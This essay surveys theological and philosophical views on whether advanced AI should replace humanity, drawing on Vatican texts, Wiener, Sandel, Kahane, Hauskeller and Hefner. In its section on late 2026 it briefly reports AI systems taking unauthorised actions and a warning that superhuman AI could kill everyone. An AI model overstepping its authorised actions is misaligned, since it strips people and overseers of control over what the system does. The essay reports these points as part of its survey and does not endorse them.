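# Theological views on advanced AI and whether humans should be replaced

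## The question and the beliefs behind it

Religious thinkers have written about intelligent machines since at least the 1960s. Much of what they write now is about whether it would be wrong for machines to replace human beings if machines could do everything we do, and do it better. Theists, who believe in one God who made the world, give several incompatible answers, which depend heavily on what each of them thinks human beings are for.

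Most everyday objections to automation are about quality, such as software misreading a scan or a chatbot giving bad advice. The words "and do it better" exclude these objections, which no longer apply once the machine does the job well. The remaining question is whether human beings have a claim to their place that does not depend on being the best at anything.

A theist can also reject the supposition, and Vatican officials often do. In *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), two departments of the papal administration, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education, grant that AI performs sophisticated tasks but deny that it thinks. They are more guarded about morals, writing that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment". The word "currently" leaves open the possibility that it later could. Anyone who rests the whole case on what machines cannot do has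 to recheck it with each new machine, so the harder version of the question, in which the machines succeed, needs a separate answer.

### Four kinds of replacement

People who argue about replacement often mean different things by it. In the mildest sense, AI replaces people at particular tasks, as when software reads X-rays in place of a radiologist. The two dicasteries list medical diagnosis among the fields in which AI can already "augment or even supersede" human work.

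Machines can also take over relationships and offices, roles in which it matters who fills them. A lonely man who confides in a chatbot instead of a friend has accepted such a substitute, and so would a parish that let a machine hear confessions. Pope Leo XIV was thinking of the family when he warned against "reducing persons and relationships to data and simulations" in an address on 21 August 2026 (Vatican, 2026).

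If a government let an AI system decide when to go to war because the system's forecasts were better than the ministers', people would still be alive, perhaps comfortably so, but they would no longer have a share in governing their common future.

In the most extreme sense, replacement means that humanity dies out, or dwindles over some generations as people stop having children, and a machine civilisation carries on. In *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), the International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican, describes present-day development as swinging between real improvements in people's lives and "dreams even of replacing humanity".

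A person can accept some of these kinds of replacement and reject others. A hospital chaplain may welcome diagnostic software but refuse to have a robot at the bedside. Someone could want machines to govern, believing they would rule more justly, and still insist that humans must continue to exist. Another person could call it tyranny for machines to govern the living, yet see nothing wrong with humanity freely choosing to have no more children and leaving the earth to its inventions. Accepting the end of humanity is almost the only position that commits someone to the others, since a world without people has no human doctors, friends or rulers. An argument about jobs therefore needs further premises before it supports any conclusion about extinction.

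By late 2026 the question had become practical. On 30 October AI researchers met at the Vatican, at the invitation of its bioethics academy and the Future of Life Institute, an American group concerned with the dangers of AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told them that the leading developers are trying to build superhuman machines and themselves admit a large chance that success would kill everyone on Earth, according to 24 Chasa's *Ватиканът събра водещи световни експерти по изкуствен интелект* (2026). Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026) reports that Leo XIV told the same gathering that machines are tools and not persons, that they should have no legal status and that nobody should leave life-or-death decisions to them. He said the most urgent need was for international institutions able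 to put agreed principles into practice. The debate had intensified over the preceding months, after AI systems took unauthorised actions and people inside the industry gave apocalyptic warnings, according to O Dia's *'Máquinas são ferramentas, não pessoas', diz papa Leão XIV* (2026). In November the pope warned in Argentina that unregulated automation endangers jobs and the dignity of workers, as reported in Open Magazine's *Pope Leo XIV Warns Unregulated AI Puts Jobs and Workers' Dignity at Risk* (2026). A succession that people chose would be a harder case for theology than the catastrophe Russell described, which hardly anyone defends.

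### What theists believe about the world

Judaism, Christianity and Islam share a set of beliefs that give the question its religious form, though each has its dissenters.

One belief is that God is distinct from the world. Everything other than God, including rivers, stars and people, is a creature and not a part of God. Altering nature is therefore not automatically sacrilege. It also follows that no creature, human or artificial, deserves worship or has a right to unlimited control.

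Most thinkers in these traditions also hold that God created the world from nothing. Genesis does not say this explicitly, and Christians often cite 2 Maccabees 7:28 instead. On this view, God gave things their existence outright, rather than shaping existing material, and he keeps them in existence. An engineer makes things in a much weaker sense, out of silicon, electricity and, in the case of today's AI, a vast stock of human writing. So a person who built a mind, however clever, would not have done what God did. This can be reassuring, because nobody can usurp an act that no creature can perform, but it can also be a warning that we make everything from materials that are not ultimately ours.

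Believers speak of creation as a gift because a God who needed nothing gained nothing by creating. The two dicasteries quote Bonaventure, a thirteenth-century Franciscan theologian, who held that God creates "not to increase his glory, but to show it forth and to communicate it". The International Theological Commission likewise describes human dignity, the worth that every human being has simply by being human, as "the result of a free gift that precedes us". If people did not earn their place in the world by being useful, they do not forfeit it by being less useful than a machine. This inference is strong for living people, but it is less clear that it gives the species a claim to go on existing, since people who are never born have received no gift that anyone could take away.

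Theists also believe that God made human beings for a purpose. In Genesis 2:15 he puts the first man in a garden to till it and keep it, which the two dicasteries read as a call to care for creation and develop it. They also speak of a call "to share, by knowledge and love, in God's own life". A machine might prove better than humans at tending creation, but nobody can know and love God on another person's behalf. A believer who thinks human life is mainly for work therefore has more to fear from capable machines than one who thinks it is for communion with God. The question of replacement also depends heavily on what it means that God made humans in his own image (Genesis 1:26–27), which theologians variously connect with an ability, a role or a relationship.

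Both sides of the dispute can also draw on the idea of sin, the human turning away from God that spoils people's relations with him and with one another. Most Christians think that every person inherits this condition. Jews and Muslims generally do not, though they agree that people do wrong and must answer for it. Sin is a reason to distrust the motives of those who build powerful machines, and to expect a machine trained on the record of human conduct to pick up human faults. But it can also make a successor without those faults look attractive. The International Theological Commission argues that the drama of human life "cannot find a solution in any form of substitution or suppression of the human", because Christ saves humanity and brings it to fulfilment. This argument has force for people who already believe in that salvation, but others will want a separate reason to think that repairing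 humanity is better than replacing it.

The final belief is that God has promised to end history with a judgement and the resurrection of the dead. This would give humans a future whatever happens on Earth, and believers disagree about whether it makes caution unnecessary.

Christians also believe in the Incarnation, which Jews and Muslims reject. This is the belief that God became a human being in Jesus. The two dicasteries write that God thereby "took on our flesh" and raised it to a new dignity. The Incarnation ties God more closely to one biological species than any belief the three religions share, so Christian arguments about successors to humanity may differ from Jewish and Muslim ones.

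### From Wiener to the Vatican texts

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, wrote an early landmark, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). He was neither a theologian nor a conventional believer. The book is based on lectures he gave at Yale and near Paris in 1962, and its title refers to the clay figure that comes to life in Jewish legend. Wiener identified three points where cybernetics touched on religion: machines that learn, machines that reproduce, and how people and machines work together.

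Wiener's main example of learning was a program for playing checkers, written by Arthur Samuel of IBM. The kind of machine Wiener describes scores each legal move on features such as the number of pieces held and the freedom to manoeuvre, then plays the move with the highest score. It learns if it adjusts how it chooses moves so as to win more often. Wiener argued that the inventor of such a machine is a limited creator who can have a real contest with his own creature. He then applied the comparison to the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, in which the Devil, himself one of God's creatures, plays against God for human souls. If that contest is genuine, God might lose it, and "omnipotence" is only a loose word for very great power.

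The analogy does not fit creation from nothing. Samuel and his program both belong to the world, and Samuel did not have to keep the program in existence while it played him. On the classical view, God keeps the Devil in existence even while the Devil contends with him. Wiener conceded that he was forcing religious situations into a cybernetic frame. J. Michael Crichton, who reviewed the book just after Wiener's death (Crichton (1964), in *Norbert Wiener on Man and His …*), found it "both fascinating and frustrating" and thought the treatment of religion fell short of what Wiener had announced.

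The moral part of the book has aged better. Wiener already regarded unemployment from automation as a present problem. He also criticised people he called gadget worshippers, who, according to *Bad Brains* (Modern, 2022), hoped that artificial intelligence would free them from the limits of conscience and responsibility. Leo XIV made much the same objection to legal personhood for AI in October 2026. He said that granting it risks "obscuring human responsibility" and leaves those who suffer harm facing "a faceless entity" (quoted in Letters from Leo, *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons*, 2026).

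Scattered proposals followed Wiener. In 1986 the computer scientist Edmund Furse suggested that programmers might one day model a saint and observe how the model behaved in various situations. Around the turn of the century, scholars trained in both computing and theology developed the subject further. In a 1998 article, Anne Foerst described building humanlike machines as an expression of the creativity that belongs to the image of God, and was willing to give up the claim that this image sets people apart from machines. In a 2002 book, Noreen Herzfeld argued that the builders of AI were looking for a companion to replace a lost relationship with God, and that no machine could be a companion.

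Papal statements came later and in quick succession. A footnote in *Chapter Three* of Leo XIV's encyclical lists several, including Pope Francis's message of December 2023 for the World Day of Peace and his speech on AI to the G7 leaders in June 2024. *Antiqua et Nova* followed on 14 January 2025. Leo became pope that year and explained that he chose his name in reference to Leo XIII, who had written on labour during an earlier industrial revolution. According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed his own encyclical on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, and it came out ten days later. In *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Leo denies that technology is in itself "a force antagonistic to humanity" but insists that tools do harm when people do not direct them toward the good. Also in May 2026, he set up a commission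 to coordinate the Vatican's work on AI.

### How believers reach moral conclusions

No ancient scripture mentions computers, so every religious conclusion about AI involves an inference, and the traditions differ over who may make it and which sources they may use. Protestants generally treat the Bible as the final authority. Orthodox Christians read it with the early councils and the Church Fathers. Catholics hold scripture and church tradition together and give the pope and bishops the authority to interpret both. Jewish scholars interpret the Torah through the Talmud and centuries of later rulings. Muslim jurists start from the Qur'an and the reported practice of Muhammad and extend them by analogy and consensus.

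Reason has a place in all of these, and Catholics give it a particularly large one through natural law, the idea that people can discover some moral truths without revelation by reflecting on human nature and what is good for it. This explains why the two dicasteries wrote *Antiqua et Nova* especially for parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, but also for anyone who thinks that technology should serve the human person and the common good. A Catholic can put a natural-law argument to someone who thinks Genesis is a myth, but an argument from the Incarnation depends on Christian belief.

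The three Vatican texts differ in rank, and none of them binds anyone outside the Catholic Church. An encyclical is a letter from the pope to the Church, and often to the wider world, and is among the most authoritative forms of ordinary papal teaching. Catholics owe it serious assent, although popes do not normally use encyclicals to define infallible doctrine. *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*, a commentary, describes Leo's letter as a step up from *Antiqua et Nova*, which two Vatican departments issued, because the letter has the full weight of Catholic social teaching. Not everything in the letter carries equal weight, however. In a passage that 24 Chasa quotes, the letter says the Church claims no final opinion on many concrete questions and encourages honest debate among experts. A Catholic is therefore freer to dispute a proposal for regulating AI than to deny that every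 person has dignity.

*Antiqua et Nova* ranks below the encyclical. It is official guidance, in which the two departments apply existing doctrine to a new subject.

*Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* has the least formal authority, but it addresses replacement in existence directly. It comes from the International Theological Commission, which describes itself as "a space for free exchange and discussion". A group under the Spanish theologian Javier Prades López prepared the paper, and the members debated it between 2022 and 2025 and approved it unanimously. Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, the commission's president, authorised publication on 9 February 2026 with Leo's approval, which does not make it papal teaching. The paper distinguishes transhumanism, the programme of using technology to overcome biological limits including ageing and death, from posthumanism, whose adherents deny that there is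 a human form with a special claim to be preserved. It judges the transhumanist quest for immortality naive and arrogant, and it calls posthumanism a kind of escapism that begins by devaluing the human. Catholics are free to dispute these judgements, which depend on the commission's reasons rather than its authority.

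## The view that human life is a gift and must not be replaced

The International Theological Commission objects to replacing humanity mainly because it believes human life is a gift. Leo XIV builds on the same belief in the Vatican letter *Magnifica Humanitas*, where he asks readers to safeguard "the grandeur of humanity bestowed upon us" and adds that no machine can ever replace humanity's splendour.

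On this view, God gave people both their existence and their worth, and they did nothing to earn either. Competition can take away only the standing that people win by competing. A chess champion loses her title to a stronger player because she held it by playing best. Human worth doesn't depend on being best at anything, so a machine that does everything better than people takes none of it away. The machine's better performance is therefore no reason to replace them.

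Human worth could be unearned and still be lost. Nobody earns good eyesight, and it fades anyway. A student can receive a bursary as a pure favour and still lose it by failing her exams. For human worth to be impossible to lose, God must also have given it permanently and without conditions. The commission adds this when it quotes a description of dignity as an "irrevocable gift" that each individual has from the beginning of life. It also quotes the statement that dignity is "neither claimed nor deserved". On this view, nobody can forfeit their worth by doing badly, because it never depended on how well they did.

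People can be replaced without losing their worth. An employer who replaces a clerk with software, for example, need not think that the clerk is worth less as a person. To rule out something else existing in place of humans, a believer also has to hold that humans do not exist for the sake of something they do. A hammer exists to drive nails, so its owner loses nothing that matters when a better hammer takes over. The Second Vatican Council taught in 1965 that human beings are the only creatures on earth that God willed for themselves. The commission repeats this and adds that nobody may treat a person as a mere instrument of society or even of the species. If that is right, something else could perform a person's functions better, but the person's disappearance would still be a loss.

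The argument therefore doesn't give radiologists a special claim to read X-rays. It applies most clearly to people who are already alive. The commission asks who could claim the right to say no to a human life and to stop a "personal story that has begun". If humans died out because they no longer had children, nobody would have stopped such a story.

Some of the commission's statements might apply to a peaceful extinction. It writes that God thought of each person and willed them before forming them in the womb, and that only God can decide who is born and who dies. Taken literally, the claim about birth would forbid couples to plan their families even in the ways that the Catholic Church permits. Priests and nuns choose to have no children, and Catholics don't think this wrongs anybody. To object to a peaceful extinction, the commission would need to show that humanity as a whole has a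 duty to have children, even though each person does not. It comes closest when it quotes a description of life as "received as a gift to be generated in others", but it does not develop this into a duty to continue the species.

### What people may do with the gift

The commission calls life a gift but does not conclude that people must not change it. It describes the gift as a task, since nobody is born fully formed and everybody has to work out who they will be. People do this when they marry, emigrate, learn a language or take up new customs. The commission compares the process to sewing a suit to measure rather than putting on a ready-made uniform.

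It does set some bounds. People should start from the body they have, including its sex, and should not treat it as raw material. They become themselves only by giving themselves to others. They should also stay open to God, whose plans for them may be larger than their own.

The commission illustrates this with the child, since everyone starts life as somebody's son or daughter, and other people have to want and welcome us before we can do anything for them. The commission complains that transhumanists forget this. It says that life is "given, not produced". A customer who orders a product specifies what it must do and sends it back if it fails, whereas parents who welcome a child have set no specification that the child could fail to meet.

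The view that human life is a gift explains why a believer might recoil from treating humanity as an outdated product, but it does not show that something produced has no worth. The Catholic Church opposes in vitro fertilisation partly because it sees the procedure as making a child as one makes a product, but it teaches that a child conceived this way has the same dignity as any other. So how a being came to exist cannot settle its worth, and a Catholic who wants to deny that an artificial mind could matter needs a different argument.

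Leo ends his discussion of gift and limits by writing that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed". He presumably does not mean surpassed in performance, since machines already surpass people at chess and arithmetic. The commission helps clarify the point by approving of the desire to go beyond oneself when this means openness to what lies beyond human nature, while rejecting the idea of overcoming humanity when this implies "the replacement or suppression of the human". It holds that God can raise people above their present condition, a teaching called deification, but that they remain human when he does.

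Pope Benedict XVI had warned against a related ambition in *Caritas in Veritate* (2009), his encyclical on economic and social development. In a passage that the commission quotes, he wrote that people's development suffers if they claim to be "solely responsible" for what they become. He thought the development of whole peoples also goes wrong if humanity believes it can re-create itself through the wonders of technology. He regarded technology as answering a vocation from God, but he objected to people who spend so much time on how to do things that they stop asking why.

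It is hard to see how anyone could be solely responsible for what they become. The philosopher Michael Hauskeller (2011), in *Human Enhancement and the Giftedness of Life*, points out that it takes talent to create talent. To give myself a gift for music, I must already be able to want it, judge it worth having and bring it about. However far the technology goes, people will always start with some abilities they did not give themselves. This supports Benedict's view that self-creation is an illusion, but it makes the danger less obvious. Nobody can carry out an impossible project, so any harm would have to come from believing it is possible.

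In a footnote, Hauskeller also gives the warning more practical force. Talk of humanity choosing what it will be treats humanity as one person, but in most cases, he notes, some people would choose what others will be. "Humanity re-creates itself" would then describe a few designers deciding for everyone who comes after them.

A critic can reply that a gift belongs to whoever receives it. If an aunt gives her nephew a house, he may knock down a wall or give the house to someone else, and it is not clear why life should be different. Hauskeller agrees that the recipient does not have to return a gift, but he thinks that accepting one creates an informal obligation to look after it. Someone who throws a present in the bin and says "it's mine" has misunderstood what a present is, even though the giver has no right to demand gratitude.

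On this account people may alter the gift with care, and they may certainly pass it on, as parents do. People who built artificial minds could perhaps say that they were passing it on too, but the comparison with parents supports, at most, making new minds alongside human ones, because nobody has to give up life to pass it on. Parents go on living after their children are born, and a civilisation could have artificial heirs without disappearing.

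Believers also tend to mix the idea of a gift with that of a trust. The commission says that people received the world as a gift and must account to God for how they look after it. In ordinary life the two are different, since the nephew answers to nobody for his own house but would answer for one he held in trust. A theist who says that humans may not dispose of human life is probably relying on the idea of a trust at least as much as on that of a gift.

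### Whether the argument works without God

Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, thinks that people without religion also have reason to see life as a gift. He was objecting to the redesign of people through drugs and genetic engineering, not to their replacement by machines. He first made the case in *What's Wrong with Enhancement* (2002), a discussion paper for the President's Council on Bioethics, an American advisory body on which he served. He then wrote an essay for the Atlantic Monthly, *The Case Against Perfection* (2004). He later extended the essay into a short book, as a former member of the council's staff recounts in The New York Sun's *The Hubris of Genetic Enhancement*.

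Sandel sets aside the usual objections and asks whether anything still seems wrong. One of his cases is a Virginia clinic that let parents choose a child's sex by sorting sperm before conception. No embryo died, and the clinic only served couples who already had more children of one sex and wanted one of the other, so it was not catering to a general preference for boys. The parents also took no choice away from the child, because no child chooses its own genes. Sandel still finds choices of this kind troubling because of the parents' "drive to master the mystery of birth".

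Sandel thinks that parenthood normally teaches what the theologian William F. May called "openness to the unbidden". We choose friends and spouses partly for their qualities, but we take our children as they come. Sandel borrows May's distinction between accepting love, which affirms a child as he or she is, and transforming love, which seeks the child's well-being. He thinks that parents owe their children both, and that they go wrong when they try to improve their children at the expense of accepting them. Parents can do this through genetic engineering, but also through a punishing schedule of tutors and tennis camps.

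In the 2002 paper, Sandel also imagines engineers altering the gene that makes hens want to roam, so that they are content in small cages. The hens would suffer less, and nobody would have interfered with a person's freedom. If the idea is still disturbing, Sandel thinks, it must be because even animal life is not ours to master without limit. His objection therefore does not rest on any special human worth, and it cannot by itself explain why replacing humans in particular would be wrong.

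He also argues that society would suffer if people could choose their talents. Others would blame them for the talents they lacked. A basketball coach who now blames a player for standing in the wrong place might one day blame him for being too short. People would also have less reason to help one another. Health insurance works because people do not know who will fall ill, so they are willing to pool their risks. Those who could be sure of good health would leave the pool. Similarly, successful people have reason to share what they earn because their talents are largely luck. They would find it easier to keep everything if they thought of those talents as their own work.

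None of this requires a God. A reviewer of Sandel's book on the academic blog Crooked Timber thought he had at least given reasons that "pass secular muster" (*The Case Against Perfection*, 2007). This seems right about solidarity, but luck supports a weaker conclusion than the one the commission wants. If my abilities are luck, I have a reason to share what they bring me, but it doesn't follow that I have a worth that nobody may ever override.

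Other philosophers doubt Sandel's account of what drives people to enhance themselves or their children. Kamm (2006), in *What Is and Is Not Wrong with Enhancement?*, asks whether a desire for mastery is really the motive, and whether that motive would make enhancement impermissible. An act can be permissible even when its motive is bad. For example, a surgeon may operate out of vanity on a patient who needs the operation. A critic on a blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics complains that Sandel offers too little evidence that the people he calls Promethean have any such drive, and adds that Zeus punished Prometheus over the gift of fire but let humans keep it.

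The Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane (2011), in *Mastery Without Mystery*, makes the more basic objection that theists do not value the unbidden in the first place. An event can be unbidden for one person even though somebody else chose it, as when a speaker cancels at the last minute and surprises the organisers. It is absolutely unbidden only if no agent chose it. Kahane argues that if God exists, nothing is absolutely unbidden. He mentions that the Moravian Church, a Protestant movement, once drew lots to decide whether a couple should marry. The Moravians believed that the lots expressed God's will rather than chance.

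If God does not exist, chance has no purpose, and Kahane sees no reason to leave something we care about to chance when we could make it go better. He also denies that mastery is the same as wilfulness. Parents who select genes that are likely to give their child a good life submit to a standard outside their own will. Parents who wanted to impose an arbitrary will could pick the child's traits at random, as nature already does.

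This is a serious problem for Sandel, who wants believers and unbelievers to share one attitude, but much less of a problem for the Vatican. Kahane himself allows that humility and submission to God's will might be virtues if God exists. But he also challenges theists. On most of their views, God decides what each of us is like, so if selecting a person's traits shows a vicious attitude, the same criticism might apply to God. A theist, unlike an unbeliever, can answer that God and parents are not in the same position. As Sandel describes the religious view, those who think that their powers are wholly their own doing "confuse our role with God's".

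Hauskeller argues that something can be a gift without a giver if it is good for the person who has it and that person neither earned it nor had a right to demand it. Good health is a gift in this sense, whether or not anyone bestowed it. He contrasts this attitude with that of the transhumanist philosopher Nick Bostrom, who looked forward to experiencing life "as it should have been all along". Hauskeller replies that life "should have been" better only if people have a natural right to happiness, and he does not see where such a right would come from.

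This may be enough to make gratitude, or something like it, a reasonable attitude for an atheist. Kahane disagrees, and thinks that an atheist who feels indebted to an impersonal universe is committing a kind of idolatry. But even if Hauskeller is right, he has only justified an attitude towards good fortune. On the commission's account, human worth is irrevocable because God does not take it back. Hauskeller's description of health offers no similar guarantee, because people can lose their health. An atheist who wants to say that nobody may ever replace human beings will need some other account of human worth, such as Immanuel Kant's view that rational beings have a dignity beyond any price, though that view might well cover rational machines too.

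Sandel seems to have felt this difficulty. He wrote in 2002 that we might have to choose between shaking off our unease about enhancement and finding our way to "the re-enchantment of nature". Kahane takes the remark as a sign that Sandel does not really believe his argument can stand apart from religion, and it is hard to read it any other way.

### Whether it condemns medicine

Leon Kass, who chaired the bioethics council and shares Sandel's suspicion of enhancement, did not find the idea of a gift very helpful. In a passage that Hauskeller quotes, he observes that nature's gifts also include smallpox, malaria, cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Knowing that something comes from nature is not enough to decide whether to accept it, train it or fight it.

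Sandel answers that healing lets a child's natural capacities flourish rather than overriding them. He therefore needs a line between healing and improving, and his own examples show how hard it is to draw. One boy may be short because he lacks growth hormone and another because his parents are short. They have the same trouble at school, and the same injections can make both taller. By the time Sandel wrote, American regulators had approved the hormone for healthy children whom doctors expected to be among the shortest one per cent of adults. A reviewer in the Jesuit magazine America concluded that Sandel, like nearly everyone else who has tried, did not get as far as defining the difference.

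Hauskeller has a neater solution. He thinks that Kass confuses what is merely given with what is a gift. A gift has to be good for the recipient, or at least the giver has to mean it to be. Malaria is therefore not normally a gift, and curing it does not insult a giver. This distinction allows medicine, but it depends on a judgement about what is good. People who favour enhancement will say that ageing and forgetting half of what one reads are not good either, and nobody can show that they are wrong just by appealing to the idea of a gift.

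The commission does not draw the line either. It says that people should not resign themselves to every limitation, but admits that disability is "very delicate ground". It denies that God directly wills the disabilities people are born with, but also says that a disability can be an inescapable part of who someone is and can be an occasion for goodness, wisdom and beauty. These points give a parent deciding whether to accept a treatment for a deaf child reasons on both sides, but don't settle the decision.

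The line between healing and enhancement matters less to the question of replacement than it does to Sandel's argument. A doctor who cures a girl of leukaemia changes a great deal in her body, but does so for her sake, and she survives to benefit. Even a drug that doubled her memory would be for her benefit. If machines replaced humanity, no human would be left to benefit. A believer can therefore approve of medicine, stay undecided about memory drugs, and still say that replacement discards the gift. The cases in between are harder. If surgeons replaced someone's brain with electronics one piece at a time, people would disagree about whether the patient was still there, and they would need a theory of what a person is before they could apply the gift argument.

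### Limits, compassion and love

Leo also argues, in paragraphs 118 to 122 of the encyclical, that limits make compassion and love possible. People fall ill, get tired and grow old, so they need each other. Someone who sits up all night with a sick friend gives up sleep she needs, which is part of why her company means something to the friend. If nobody could be hurt or lack anything, it would be harder to say what kindness was.

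The commission similarly treats dependence and vulnerability as part of every human life and repeats the Second Vatican Council's teaching that people can fully find themselves only by giving themselves away.

In paragraph 120 Leo goes further and argues that ending all suffering would also end love. This is in tension with Christian hope. In Revelation 21:4 God wipes away every tear, and there is no more death, mourning or pain. Yet Paul writes that love never ends (1 Corinthians 13:8), and Christians expect the blessed to love God and one another more fully than anyone does now. The commission itself says that God's grace overcomes limitation and transience, and it describes the Christian hope as "the fullness of risen life". Most classical theologians also hold that God cannot suffer in his divine nature. If God and the saints love without suffering, love as such cannot require suffering.

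Leo's defenders could say that he is talking only about life on earth, where people learn to love by carrying one another's burdens. The saints no longer suffer, but they have already learned to love. That would explain why abolishing suffering now might be a loss even though God's abolishing it at the end would not be. However, many Christians expect children who died in infancy to be in heaven, and those children never learned to love in this way. If God can bring them to love perfectly anyway, people don't strictly need to carry one another's burdens to learn to love.

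They could also say that it matters how suffering ends. The commission describes the risen Christ as having a "wounded and transfigured heart", so God transformed his suffering rather than deleting it. Technology might end suffering only by numbing people or making them indifferent to losing each other, and a person who could lose a child without grief would probably not have loved the child. This is a good objection to some ways of ending suffering, but it does not apply to a treatment that removed a disease and left the patient's affections as they were.

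The argument seems more promising for a Christian if it drops suffering and keeps dependence. Love needs people who can receive something from one another, and people in heaven are still creatures who receive everything from God. Leo would then be criticizing the ambition to need nobody. This fits what happened after vaccination ended smallpox, since there is no sign that families have loved each other less. But this version gives up the literal claim about suffering, and it leaves Christians free to want medicine to end as much suffering as it can.

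Human limits are also a weak reason not to replace humans. An invulnerable machine could not share a patient's condition, but an engineer might try to build one that breaks down, runs short of what it needs and can lose things it cares about. If having limits were what mattered, that machine would meet the standard too. To explain why it should still not replace us, Leo has to return to the belief that God gave human beings life and wants them to have it.

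### Whether some lives would seem expendable

The Vatican letter discusses transhumanism and posthumanism in paragraphs 115 to 118. In paragraph 117, Leo argues that if we treat human beings as something to surpass, some lives will begin to seem expendable. This could happen long before any machine could replace anybody. People who saw present-day humans as a stage on the way to something better might rank one another by how close each was to the next stage, with the old, the sick and the slow last. The commission similarly fears theories of progress that abandon the weak, and asks readers to look at history from the side of its victims.

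Sandel's essay recounts that in the late 1960s the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer hoped a new, voluntary genetics would permit "the conversion of all the unfit to the highest genetic level". The people he wanted to rescue included 50 million "normal" Americans with an IQ below 90. The essay also describes a sperm bank that the philanthropist Robert Graham opened in 1980 to counteract what he called "retrograde humans", and which he hoped to stock with sperm from Nobel laureates. Neither man proposed to force anyone, but both sorted people into better and worse specimens. This suggests that people who set out to improve the species can slip into talking this way even without a dictatorship.

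But such talk does not always lead to harm. Sinsheimer wanted to benefit the people he ranked low, and Graham's sperm bank closed in 1999 without changing the species. The old eugenicists did far worse, sterilising and segregating people against their will. Defenders of a new "liberal" eugenics, such as the philosopher Nicholas Agar, think the state can prevent this from happening again by staying neutral about what sort of children parents should have. Wanting something better also does not always involve contempt for what exists now. Many parents hope their children will surpass them and do not feel expendable as a result.

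Leo's warning is more convincing where someone would be harmed. If Stuart Russell is right that the leading AI developers see a large chance of killing everyone, it matters whether those developers think superhuman machines would be worth more than the people at risk. Someone who thought so could accept odds that the rest of us would reject. An atheist can share this worry without believing that anyone gave us our lives. The worry is a reason to keep people who hold such a view away from decisions about other people's survival, but it doesn't show that the view is false, since a dangerous belief can still be true. To argue that the view is false, Leo has to rely on the claim that life is a gift.

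## The view that making new things is a human vocation

People who see life as a gift usually agree that the gift includes the ability to make things. Some Christians go further and speak of a creative vocation, a call from God to make new things and so share in his creative work. On this view, an engineer who builds an intelligent machine may be doing what God made her to do rather than taking over a role that belongs to God.

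The clearest biblical example is the craftsman Bezalel. In Exodus 31, God tells Moses that he has filled Bezalel with the spirit of God and with skill in gold, silver, bronze, stone and wood, so that he can make the tent where Israel will worship. Technical skill can therefore be a spiritual gift. But Bezalel works to a pattern that God has shown Moses, and God then commands the Sabbath, when all work must stop. In the next chapter, Moses' brother Aaron turns the people's gold earrings into a calf for them to worship. A Christian could say that AI is like Bezalel's work when people build it to serve God and their neighbours, and like Aaron's when they build it so that they can trust it instead of God.

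Dorothy Sayers, the English detective novelist, gave the vocation a broader basis in *The Mind of the Maker* (1941). She pointed out that readers of Genesis have learned little about God except that he creates when they reach the verse about the image of God. She concluded that humans share his desire and ability to make things. She compared the Trinity to three parts of making a book: the Idea, which is the whole work as the author conceives it; the Energy that gives it form; and the Power it has over readers. She also thought that artists come closer than other makers to creating from nothing, because a carpenter destroys a tree to make a table, while Shakespeare could make Falstaff without destroying Hamlet.

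J. R. R. Tolkien used the humbler word "sub-creator". In "On Fairy-Stories", which he first gave as a lecture in 1939, he described a storyteller as making a secondary world that the reader's mind can enter, and said that people make things because they were made in the likeness of a Maker. In his poem "Mythopoeia" he insisted that humans keep this right even though they have misused it. If he was right, the harms that inventors have done do not show that nobody should invent. But Tolkien is awkward for an AI company to cite, because he distrusted machinery, which he associated with the wish to impose one's will on the world more quickly.

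### Hefner's created co-creator

Philip Hefner, an American Lutheran theologian, coined the term "created co-creator" in a 1984 textbook essay and developed it in *The Human Factor* (1993). Under his definition, quoted in Lorrimar's *The Scientific Character of Philip Hefner's "Created Co-Creator"* (2017), human beings exist to act in freedom and to "birth the future that is most wholesome for the nature that has birthed us". By "nature" Hefner means our genes, the whole human community, and the living world we belong to.

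Hefner calls humans "created co-creators." They are "created" because they inherit genes they did not choose and depend on an ecosystem they did not build. They evolved, as other creatures did, so Hefner denies that they are superior to the rest. "Co-creator" refers to their freedom to make decisions and to tell the stories that make sense of those decisions. Hefner thinks they have this freedom by nature, because human genes produce an organism that has to make decisions to survive. Even so, as Lorrimar explains, he regards human creativity as derived from God's.

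An engineer who accepts that she is "created" knows that she is not God, has limits and must answer for what she makes, but she does not yet know which machines to leave unbuilt. She also needs to know what "wholesome" means. Hefner expected people to reach a consensus about this and said that the benefits must be observable. Lorrimar asks what we should do when the interests of different parts of nature compete, and doubts that science could answer. The same problem comes up with AI. A system that speeds up the search for new drugs may also make it easier to design poisons, and two sincere co-creators could disagree about whether to build it.

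In one lecture, Metanexus' *Created to Be Creators*, Hefner said that the fundamental challenge of the time was to understand how people should direct their creativity. In another, Metanexus' *Experience Contains More Ideas than We Have Words*, he admitted that he had a theory of what humans are but no plan of action. He was more definite about what he opposed. Leon Kass, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the environmental writer Bill McKibben all feared that technology would damage something essential in human beings, and McKibben's answer was "Enough!" Hefner replied that a creature made to create does not fulfil its purpose by pulling back.

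The best point in the engineer's favour is probably that declining to build something can be a bad choice. If she could make a system that detects tuberculosis in places with no doctors, and she doesn't because she is afraid of playing God, patients will die whom she might have saved. But this argument only works against people who want to stop building altogether. Someone can want the tuberculosis system and still think nobody should try to build a machine that surpasses human beings at everything.

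### Whether "co-creator" erases the difference between God and creatures

Critics have called Hefner's idea unfaithful to scripture, blasphemous and dangerous to the environment. The theological complaint is mainly about the prefix "co-", which makes humans sound like God's colleagues. Peterson (2004), in *The Created Co-Creator*, reads it in roughly this way. He says Tolkien's sub-creator may show initiative locally, but the master task always belongs to God. In his view, Hefner's word suggests a partnership in which humans are "as much in control or responsible for creation as God is" and the future has no blueprint.

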